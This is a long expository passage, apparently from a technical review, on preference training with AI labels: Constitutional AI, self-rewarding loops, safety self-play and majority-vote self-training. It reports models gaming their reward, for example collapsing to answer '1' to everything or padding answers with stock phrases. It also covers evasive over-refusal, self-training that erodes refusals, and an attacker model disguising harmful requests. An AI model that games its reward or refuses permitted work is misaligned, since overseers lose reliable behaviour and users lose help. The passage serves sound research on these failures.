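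1. Collect prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model wrote another 140,335 in the same style.
2. Have the helpful assistant answer each prompt, then criticise its own answer according to one of the sixteen principles, drawn at random.
3. Have it rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. Repeat the criticism and revision until there are four revisions.
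4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with the assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts that people had written.
5. Have this SFT model write two answers to each harmful prompt, and have a labeller pick the less harmful one.
6. Train one reward model on those 182,831 AI labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
7. Run reinforcement learning from the SFT model, using the same prompts and almost a million more that a model had written.

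In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. It then criticises its own answer because doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revised answer advises against hacking the wifi for those reasons.

The revisions gave reinforcement learning some harmless answers to reward. A model that always complies would write two harmful answers to each harmful prompt, and the labeller could only pick the less harmful one.

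The first revision removed most of the harm, and the researchers saw little change from later ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions that followed were usually better than the original answers. Criticising first gave less harmful revisions than directly asking for a rewrite when the model was small, but made no noticeable difference when it was large. A reward model trained on human labels scored each successive revision as more harmless but less helpful. This loss of helpfulness is one reason to mix ordinary answers into the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

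The researchers tested whether a model could do the labelling by giving it 438 pairs of answers with known winners, including 217 pairs they had written to be difficult. Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels did best, but large language models that reasoned before choosing came close. The trend with model size suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would catch up.

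Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in open-ended conversations, choosing between two models' answers at every turn. The researchers converted 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons, covering 24 saved checkpoints, into Elo scores. A model with a 100-point lead on this scale is preferred about 64% of the time.

The policy trained with AI labels was significantly more harmless than both the SFT model and a policy trained with human labels for helpfulness and harm. It lost little helpfulness as a result, and it was less harmful than the human-label policy at any given level of helpfulness. Letting the labeller reason before choosing made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The SFT model was less helpful than either of the policies trained on human labels, and more harmful than the one trained to avoid harm. Training with AI labels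 therefore improved considerably on what the revisions had achieved.

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that" and could keep giving them for the rest of a conversation. The researchers reported that the new assistant was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections.

### What the raters had been told

Part of this advantage may come from a change in the instructions. For the test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The people who labelled the older assistant's training data had no such instruction, and their labels probably rewarded evasive answers because those are always harmless.

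The researchers trained the human-labelled policy to avoid harm in any way it could, and trained the other on principles that also discouraged evasiveness. They then tested both policies against the standard in those principles. The human-labelled policy's harmlessness score declined late in training, and the researchers suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive. The experiment shows that written principles can produce an assistant that declines harmful requests without being evasive. It can't show that a model judges harm better than people do, because that would require people to relabel the same pairs under the new instructions.

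A second measure depends less on the instructions. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a whole conversation, from 0 to 4, and used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. The policy trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training, while those trained on human or AI labels for harm became less harmful. Bai and colleagues warn that raters may have used the scale differently from one another, and results on hand-picked prompts are weak evidence of how the policies behave in ordinary use.

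Lee and colleagues provide better evidence that AI labels can match human ones on harm. Their AI labels also led to harmless answers more often than human labels did. But their raters judged only whether an answer was harmful, so they did not penalize evasive answers.

### Harsh answers and stock phrases

Training for too long made the Constitutional AI policies worse in ways that their reward model didn't penalize. Some became too harsh with people who asked harmful questions. Others added the same reassurance, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. One policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were.

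Over-optimization happens when training amplifies a small bias in the preference comparisons. For example, responses with a kind closing line may win slightly more often whatever the question, just as responses with bulleted lists might.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage answers that were accusatory or overreacted. This seemed to help, judging from the samples they read. A developer can catch stock phrases with less work by counting how often the same sentence appears in a few hundred answers from each checkpoint.

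Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores of the revisions, though the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, produced an effective one from 15 of its 58 candidate principles. A short list is also easier for people to check for gaps and contradictions.

### Constitutional AI on a small open model

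Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Llama 3 8B. The model first learned to follow instructions by training on answers written by GPT-4, then criticised and revised its own answers to harmful prompts. Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the revisions and ran DPO on about 5,000 pairs, which were labelled by GPT-4o rather than by the Llama model itself.

| | Before | After |
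|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Harmful answers fell by two fifths, but the model still gave them to 42% of the prompts. Most of the loss in helpfulness came in the second turn, where the user asks a follow-up question.

The trained model also sometimes repeated its closing line over and over, offering further help and wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the SFT data, where many of the model's revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis. He calls this model collapse and concludes that small models may struggle to improve themselves because their output isn't good enough.

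The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Zhang didn't retrain the model on cleaned revisions or test a larger one, so the repetition could come from bad data rather than the model's size. The original procedure also mixed a lot of helpfulness data into both stages, while Zhang's used only harmful prompts. A 52-billion-parameter model might also have become less helpful under those conditions. Anyone repeating the method on a small model should filter the revisions for repeated text before SFT and keep ordinary prompts in both stages.

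### Refusals after self-training

Yuan and colleagues reported no safety evaluation of the original self-rewarding models. One would be useful because their rubric, which Wang and colleagues used again in 2025, has no criterion for harm. A model that applied the rubric literally would give five points to a thorough answer to a harmful request, and one or zero to a plain refusal. If the prompts included such requests, DPO would then train the model to comply, unless its earlier safety training led it to ignore the rubric. Adding a criterion for harm or removing harmful prompts would be an easy precaution.

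The nearest direct evidence comes from a different kind of self-training, in which models train on tasks they generate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave several standard sets of harmful requests to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after this training. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. In another, AgentGen, a model creates environments and planning tasks to train on.

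Every model became less safe. To see how, Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout the run. The self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful.

A third method, SEAgent, trains a model to operate a computer and sets it harder tasks as it improves. After training, the model carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

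The researchers then gave one of the trained models a short round of safety training. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

These models learned from tasks, not from preferences between their own answers, so the effect may differ in size in self-rewarding training. It is also unclear whether self-training caused the effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning also made it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Any further training that leaves out examples of refusal may weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Shao and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself. A fairer control would be the same model after equally long training on tasks from an outside source.

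In either case, the precaution for a developer is to test the model after every round on a fixed set of harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound alarming. The second set is needed because a model can score well on the first by refusing everything. The decline in Shao and colleagues' tests was gradual, so a comparison with only the previous round could miss it, and each round needs to be compared with the original model.

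### Self-play designed for safety

Some self-play methods target safety directly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites plain requests to trick the defender. Half of the requests are harmful, and the attacker disguises them; the other half are harmless, and it makes them look suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and separate safety models judge the result. Reinforcement learning then updates the shared model in both roles.

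If each part of the game's reward is worth one point, the defender scores as follows, and the attacker gets the opposite:

| Request | Defender's answer | For harm | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps safely | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

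The last row stops the defender from winning by refusing everything. The second row differs from the aim of Constitutional AI, which was for the assistant to engage with harmful requests. The safety model determines whether a reasoned objection counts as a refusal here.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. In that version, a harmful answer earns less than zero, a refusal earns zero, and a safe and helpful answer earns more than zero. If one prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would do best to send it every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. The proof counts an answer as safe if the reward model rates it safe, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

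The researchers trained five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. They report that, on models that already had safety training, the method cut successful attacks by 95% in the best case. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept repeating a few types of attack, such as asking for a disinformation campaign. Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more varied.

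The game's reward covers only harm and refusal, so training on it alone could make the model worse at ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues saw this in lower AlpacaEval scores. They could counter it by mixing in SFT on answers the model had written before the game began.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger system in which a separate attacker trains against several defenders at once. It reports that the defenders also became more robust to attacks they hadn't trained on. Both systems depend on an outside judge of harm, so they are closer to labelled preference tuning than to SPIN.

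### The methods side by side

The table covers evidence from this section and earlier ones. "Human input" means what people have to supply for the method itself, excluding evaluation.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Human input | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a stronger model | Human raters found it about equal to human labels; imitating the stronger model may do as well | 88% harmless answers, against 76% with human labels | Labelling instructions, and a sample of human labels to check them | Training amplifies the labeller's habits |
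| Constitutional AI | Crowdworkers saw little loss | More harmless than with human labels, but the raters' instructions favoured it | Principles, worked examples, and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | Harsh answers and stock phrases after long training |
| Labels from a weaker model | About equal to human labels on dialogue, by reward-model scores; poor on mathematics | Reward-model scores only | Human labels to train the labeller | Consistent errors that more data won't remove |
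| Self-rewarding training | Between no gain and 16 points of length-controlled win rate | Not measured in the original experiment or the two comparisons above | Example answers, judging examples and a rubric | Longer answers, and random labels if the model judges badly |
| SPIN | Benchmark gains in the first experiment; little or none over SFT in later ones | Not measured in the studies described here | A reference answer for every prompt, from a person or a teacher | Training towards reference answers that are no better than the policy's |
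| Self-play for safety | Can fall unless training includes ordinary answers | Up to 95% fewer successful attacks | Harmful and harmless requests, and whatever labels trained the safety model | Harm that the safety model doesn't recognise |

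## Degradation caused by the labeller's errors

Preference tuning moves a policy towards whatever raises the labeller's score. This includes both better answers and answers the labeller overrates, and the labels don't distinguish between them. Early in training, the policy still writes many bad answers, so most of the gain comes from learning to avoid them. Later, exploiting the labeller's mistakes becomes the easier way to raise the score. The over-trained Constitutional AI models developed their stock reassurances in this later stage.

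Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced the curve of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It supplied the labels, smaller reward models learned from them, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

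$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at $d=2.7$ and is back at its starting level by $d=7.4$.

That curve describes a single run against a fixed reward model. Collecting fresh labels each round reduces the staleness described earlier, but it can't correct a mistake the labeller makes on both old and new answers.

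### What later rounds select for

A constant bias can do more damage in each round. For example, suppose the labeller's score is an answer's quality plus 0.5 times its length. Among the policy's answers, quality and length are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and training keeps the one with the highest score.

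On average, the best of four draws from a normal distribution lies 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If quality has a spread of $s$ and length keeps its spread of 1, the expected gains are

$$\text{quality: }\frac{1.03\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+0.25}},\qquad \text{length: }\frac{1.03\times 0.5}{\sqrt{s^2+0.25}}.$$

In the last column of the table, each unit of length lowers an answer's value to readers by 0.2, on the assumption that they mildly dislike padding.

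| Spread in quality | Gain in quality | Gain in length | Gain in the labeller's score | Share of that gain due to length | Gain in value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 41% | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 74% | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.52 | 96% | −0.18 |

The labeller gives length the same weight in every row, but the policy changes because training removes its worst answers and leaves answers of similar quality. Late rounds therefore mostly make answers longer. The labeller's score still rises by 0.60 when the spread in quality is 0.3, so a developer who watched only that score would see slower progress and no sign of harm.

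The result depends on the spread in quality shrinking faster than the spread in length. If both shrank at the same rate, length would account for 20% of the gain in every round. But the example fits the self-rewarding runs on Mistral 7B Instruct, where the length-controlled win rate peaked after one round while the answers kept getting longer.

### When the labeller is also the policy

An outside labeller with this bias would do the same harm. A policy that labels its own answers has the further problem that its errors in judging tend to match its errors in writing. If a model has learned a false date, it writes the date in its answers and also scores those answers as correct. Training on these labels raises the probability the model assigns to the false date, so more answers contain it in the next round, and no outside label corrects it.

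The simplest form of self-labelling is a majority vote. The policy answers a question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, showed that with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, each round of training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, if the model gives that answer 40% of the time, its share rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

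They prove that the policy ends up always giving its initial majority answer if the majority never changes and every step makes that answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof and points out that the reward then misleads the policy whenever the policy's most likely answer is wrong. This is common on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority, according to Wu, Tan and colleagues in *Beyond Majority Voting*.

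He and colleagues (not the group behind *AIR*) also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence in its own output. On 22 of the problems, training made the model more confident in its first answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Training changed whether the answer was correct on only three problems.

### Self-training by majority vote

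Mathematics problems are useful for studying these errors because researchers can hide the correct answers during training and later use them to see which labels were wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way.

1. The policy writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. The most common final answer to each problem becomes its label.
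3. Solutions that reach this answer earn 1, and the others earn 0.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy once, and the updated policy supplies the next set of votes.

The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. The researchers ran the procedure on three training sets and tested the models on problems from other mathematics competitions. For comparison, they trained the same model with the correct answers as labels.

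At its peak, self-training roughly doubled the starting model's test accuracy on all three sets. On two of them, MATH and a collection of older competition problems, it did about as well as training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it also did about as well at first. Its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained with correct answers, and then collapsed while that model kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when self-training continued for more than two passes through the data.

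After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with "1" surrounded by unrelated words. Giving the same answer every time earned the maximum reward, because the reward depended only on whether the model's answers matched each other.

A model can collapse in this way without forgetting how to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All of its other attempts at the question also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward.

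In the collapse on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues saw the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jump suddenly at the same time as test accuracy fell. A developer who monitors only these two measures may therefore learn of a collapse too late to prevent it.

Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is no more dependable. He and colleagues found that it fell faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers. But the collapsed DAPO model wrote nearly random words around its fixed answer, which is a sign of high entropy.

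### How general the collapse is

He and colleagues tested five rewards that a model can compute from its own output, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Accuracy rose and then fell under nearly all settings, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

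How a run failed depended on the reward formula. One formula multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which favours short answers, so the model became too brief. Two others averaged the model's certainty over the tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Runs that used majority voting or a measure called self-certainty declined more gradually.

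The starting model strongly affected when collapse occurred. Under majority voting, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5 1.5B by step 200. For a version of Qwen 1.5B already trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, more than 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end of the run.

Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. With few problems, the policy can settle on a separate answer for each. All its attempts at a problem then earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing the policy towards consistency, and the simplest way to be consistent is to give every problem the same answer.

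In one of the small runs, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. The model learned the wrong answers, but its accuracy on other competition problems rose.

### The direction of the errors

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for such results. A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of prompts and applies the sum to weights that all prompts share. In their measurements, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that prompt. One wrong label therefore has little effect even on the output for its own prompt. Wrong labels do harm when many of them push the model in the same direction.

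One experiment measured how labelling errors change the direction of training updates. It used one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and corrupted the correct labels in two ways, either flipping them at random or marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It then estimated the cosine between the average update from the corrupted labels and the average update from the correct ones. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means that training on the corrupted labels would move the model away from correct answers.

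| Share of labels wrong | Random errors | Errors that depend on length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates can exceed 1 because of sampling error. Random errors weaken the update, as the earlier $2a-1$ rule predicts, but don't change its direction. Systematic errors do, and can even reverse the update at the same error rate.

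Wilson and colleagues also derive how far a batch of wrong labels turns the update. Let $R$ be the size of the sideways part of the update, relative to the correct update. Then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the $B$ prompts with a wrong label, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct gradient on one prompt. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors on different prompts point in the same direction, and $\rho_g$ measures this for the correct gradients.

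Suppose 20% of prompts have wrong labels, errors and correct gradients are equally large, and $\rho_g=0.02$, which is close to the value the researchers measured in one model. If the errors are not aligned with one another, $R$ is 0.18 with 256 prompts and 0.06 with 2,560. If they are as aligned with one another as the correct gradients are, $R$ is 0.26 with 256 prompts and 0.21 with 2,560, and no batch is large enough to bring it below 0.20.

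Majority-vote errors were almost unaligned, and the cosine for majority voting was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested. An ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters had a cosine of 0.98, measurably below 1, because it favoured the same kinds of answer on every prompt. Labellers of open-ended answers have many such biases, including a preference for length, and a larger batch won't average out the resulting errors.

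The finding doesn't contradict the later collapse. The training runs in this study lasted about 20 steps, and over nine of those steps the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A policy that answers "1" to everything makes the same error on every prompt, so the errors have probably become aligned by the time of the collapse. Even in the short runs, correct labels did better than majority votes. On MATH-500, the most common of 64 answers was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers.

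### Slowing or stopping the loop

The easiest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with their correct answers. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so it could be used to decide when to stop. For open-ended answers, a few hundred fresh human comparisons after each round could serve the same purpose. But the policy still keeps every error it has learned by then.

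Another option is to label each problem once with the starting model's majority vote and never update the labels. This made training on DAPO much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary loop did at its peak. The policy can no longer raise its reward by changing the vote. However, the starting model's mistakes remain in the labels for the whole run.

Wilson and colleagues found less support for fixed labels. A frozen model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current policy's but delivered far less of the correct update. Both results can be true, since a weaker signal that stays stable for a thousand steps may produce the same final result as a stronger one that collapses. A developer planning a short run has less reason to freeze the labels.

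Training on easier prompts also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse over three passes through the data and did about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. They could pick the easy problems without knowing the answers by keeping those on which the model's votes agreed most. This removes many problems where the majority answer is wrong, but it keeps those where the votes agree strongly on a wrong answer.

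### Having the model check its own labels

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues train a model to judge answers as well as write them. The model also acts as a "meta-judge" of its own judgements, and training favours the ones it rates higher. This can reduce careless scoring, such as a verdict that doesn't follow from the reasons given for it, but it can't remove a bias that the meta-judge shares. For example, a model that wrongly favours long answers may also give high ratings to judgements that favour them.

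*CREAM* (2024), by Wang, He and colleagues, gives less weight to labels on which successive versions of the model disagree. Measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest that such disagreement can be very common. They compared two internal signals in a self-rewarding Mistral 7B, its written scores and its DPO log-ratios. On pairs that the model has just trained on, the log-ratios mostly reproduce the previous version's labels. The model's new scores disagreed with the log-ratios on 50.0% of these pairs after the first round and 48.3% after the third, about the rate expected by chance.

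Discounting inconsistent labels should remove much of the noise. But random errors do less harm than systematic ones, and a consistency test will not detect a stable preference for longer responses in any round.

Zhou and colleagues instead look for agreement within a round, training only on pairs where the written judgement and the log-ratio favour the same response. They also add a loss that penalises disagreement between the two signals and uncertain verdicts.

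Agreement between two signals is informative when they make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and they err independently, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If one copies the other, they agree on every pair but are still right only 70% of the time. Training the signals to agree may therefore remove some of the independence that makes their agreement informative.

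Three rounds of training with both filtering and the added loss raised Mistral 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, while ordinary self-rewarding training left it almost unchanged. Without the added loss, the accuracy of the agreed labels on that model fell gradually with each round, so filtering alone may not be enough.

The filter doesn't remove mistakes that both signals share. The experiments don't show which part of the method matters most. On the base Mistral 7B, the researchers repeated the last round five times, leaving out a different component each time. The win rate fell from 24.9% to between 22.4% and 23.8%, and each drop is within the margin of error. Answers doubled in length over the three rounds, despite the method's penalty for length.

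For questions with definite answers, *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords each question and compares the votes on the two versions. On three Qwen models, its voting accuracy stayed stable while the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply. Rewording exposes answers that depend on phrasing, but a model with a false belief will usually give the same wrong answer to both versions. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the full distribution of answers instead of only the most common one, and penalizes overconfident answers and prompts on which the answers agree poorly. It could still reward a wrong answer that has moderate support.

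### Bringing in outside labels

Fresh human labels can correct errors that the model can't detect in itself. In early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, collecting new labels throughout training improved the summaries. All of those labels came from people, so the result doesn't show how many human labels a training loop would need if the model labelled most of the data itself.

Mixing in a small share of human labels may help less than hoped. Suppose that, at the stage where quality has a spread of 0.3, people who ignore length choose the best answer for one prompt in five, and the invented labeller from before chooses for the rest. The average gain in quality rises only from 0.16 to 0.19, and the gain in length falls from 0.88 to 0.71.

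The same human labels are more useful for measuring the bias. If they show that the model gives length a weight of 0.5, the developer can subtract length's contribution from every score. The gain in quality then rises to 0.31, and length stops growing. This works only for biases that the developer thinks to measure, and it doesn't remove people's own biases. People also tend to favour longer answers, so the developer has to correct the human labels for length first.

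A labeller from another model family breaks the link between the policy's writing errors and the labeller's judging errors. In the comparisons described earlier, labels from an outside model raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate but made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B's.

Using a labeller from a different model family can leave some of the error in place, because models from different families can share biases, such as favouring long or confidently worded answers. If the outside labeller stays fixed over many rounds, the policy can also learn to exploit its errors, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

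Checkable answers avoid most of these problems, because a program that checks a sum doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Even a model can do the checking if the check is easy enough. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and had the same model judge whether each of its expressions was correct. At around step 200 the judgements became less accurate, as the policy learned to produce wrong expressions that the judge accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of solutions that were actually correct kept rising. The pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

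Checking only the final answer still rewards solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every supplied test but fail on other inputs. Correct feedback on mathematics also has no effect on a labeller's preference for long answers in conversation, where no program can decide which answer is better.

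## Degradation caused by lost contrast and variety

Checking answers with a program removes the labeller's mistakes, but a policy can still get worse over repeated rounds of training. Its answers may become so similar that comparing them teaches it little, and it may lose good ways of answering that it had before training. Training may also continue past the point where its answers were best.

### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

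In self-rewarding training, the model being trained writes both answers in every pair. Wang and colleagues, whose comparison with SPIN appears above, had GPT-4o-mini score Llama 3.1 8B's pairs in each round. During training, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers (the lists of numbers it computes from each text) also became more similar.

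Wang and colleagues argue in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that this convergence makes DPO stop working. Their argument concerns the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that a pair makes to the policy:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap})\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$ is the weight from the earlier DPO example. The bracket sets the direction, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the representations of the two answers, the main theorem is

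$$\big\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the right side approaches zero. The paper concludes that the gradient vanishes and training collapses.

This conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes that the gradient changes smoothly as one answer turns into the other, but real answers differ by whole tokens. Suppose two long answers are identical except that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that the gradients cancel exactly on the opening tokens that two answers share. But at the last token, the bracket raises the model's raw score for "yes" by one unit and lowers its score for "no" by one unit, whatever their probabilities were. The pair therefore still provides a training signal, concentrated on that token.

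The gap in the weight is exactly zero at the start of every round, whatever the pairs are, yet the paper also treats a gap near zero as a sign of decay.

Progress slowed in the experiment, but training did not collapse. The ordinary self-rewarding loop's raw win rate rose from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after the next three, although scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly in the last round. Some of the shrinkage in the score gap may also come from the five-point scale, since two good answers that both score 5 have no gap.

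A better reason to worry about similar answers is that their labels are less reliable. If the quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst of seven answers differ by 2.7 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would rank two answers that far apart correctly 94% of the time. If the standard deviation shrinks to a ninth, the difference falls to 0.3 and the labeller is right only 57% of the time. The developer would then need about 34 times as many pairs for the same signal-to-noise ratio, by the earlier $1/(2a-1)^2$ rule. Even perfect labels would help less, because the chosen answer would be hardly better than the rejected one.

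### Rejected answers from an earlier model

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues take rejected answers from the initial SFT model and chosen answers from a model later than the current one. Each round goes as follows.

1. The current policy and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current policy scores all fourteen.
2. The current policy's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, so it usually comes from the initial model once the policy has improved.
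3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, and the current policy scores them. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current policy on the updated pairs, and the future model is no longer needed.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

| Training | Rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
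|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 8.8 |
| Old rejected answers only | 4 | 25.7 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Old rejected and future chosen answers | 2 | 27.9 | 29.4 | 14.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the old rejected answers. The future model added about two points of length-controlled win rate, which is within the margin of error. Each round of the full method includes two DPO runs, so two rounds take as many runs as four rounds of the ordinary loop. The full method still uses somewhat more compute, because it generates and scores three sets of answers for every two DPO runs, while the ordinary loop generates and scores two.

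The full method also beat the ordinary loop on Qwen2.5 7B (34.0% against 21.5%, corrected for length), Mistral 7B (30.6% against 25.5%) and Llama 3.1 70B (38.7% against 35.6%). On Llama 3.2 3B, it made no difference after the length correction. That model could barely improve itself to begin with, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge their method needs a self-rewarding loop that works at least a little.

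Old rejected answers probably help because they are reliably worse. In the example above, suppose the policy's average quality has risen by 1 while its spread has shrunk to a ninth. Its best answer is then about 2.5 better than the worst of seven from the initial model, and the labeller would rank the two correctly 92% of the time instead of 57%. Geng and colleagues used much the same idea when they always preferred a larger model's answers to a smaller one's.

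But the policy has already learned much of that difference. Training on the pair pushes it further from its old behaviour, including in features unrelated to quality. Llama's SFT answers averaged 1,324 characters, while the self-rewarding model's averaged 1,882 after four rounds, so pairs with old rejected answers will often teach the policy to write more. Consistent with this, the ordinary loop's raw and length-controlled win rates ended almost equal, but with old rejected answers the raw rate ended more than three points above the length-controlled rate. When AutoJ 13B supplied the labels for the full method, the raw rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% in the second round while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%.

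Old answers may also be ones the current policy would almost never write. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that making such answers even less likely teaches the model little and can also make good answers less likely. In one run on a 410-million-parameter model, ordinary DPO widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers by lowering the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.4 and of chosen answers by 11.9.

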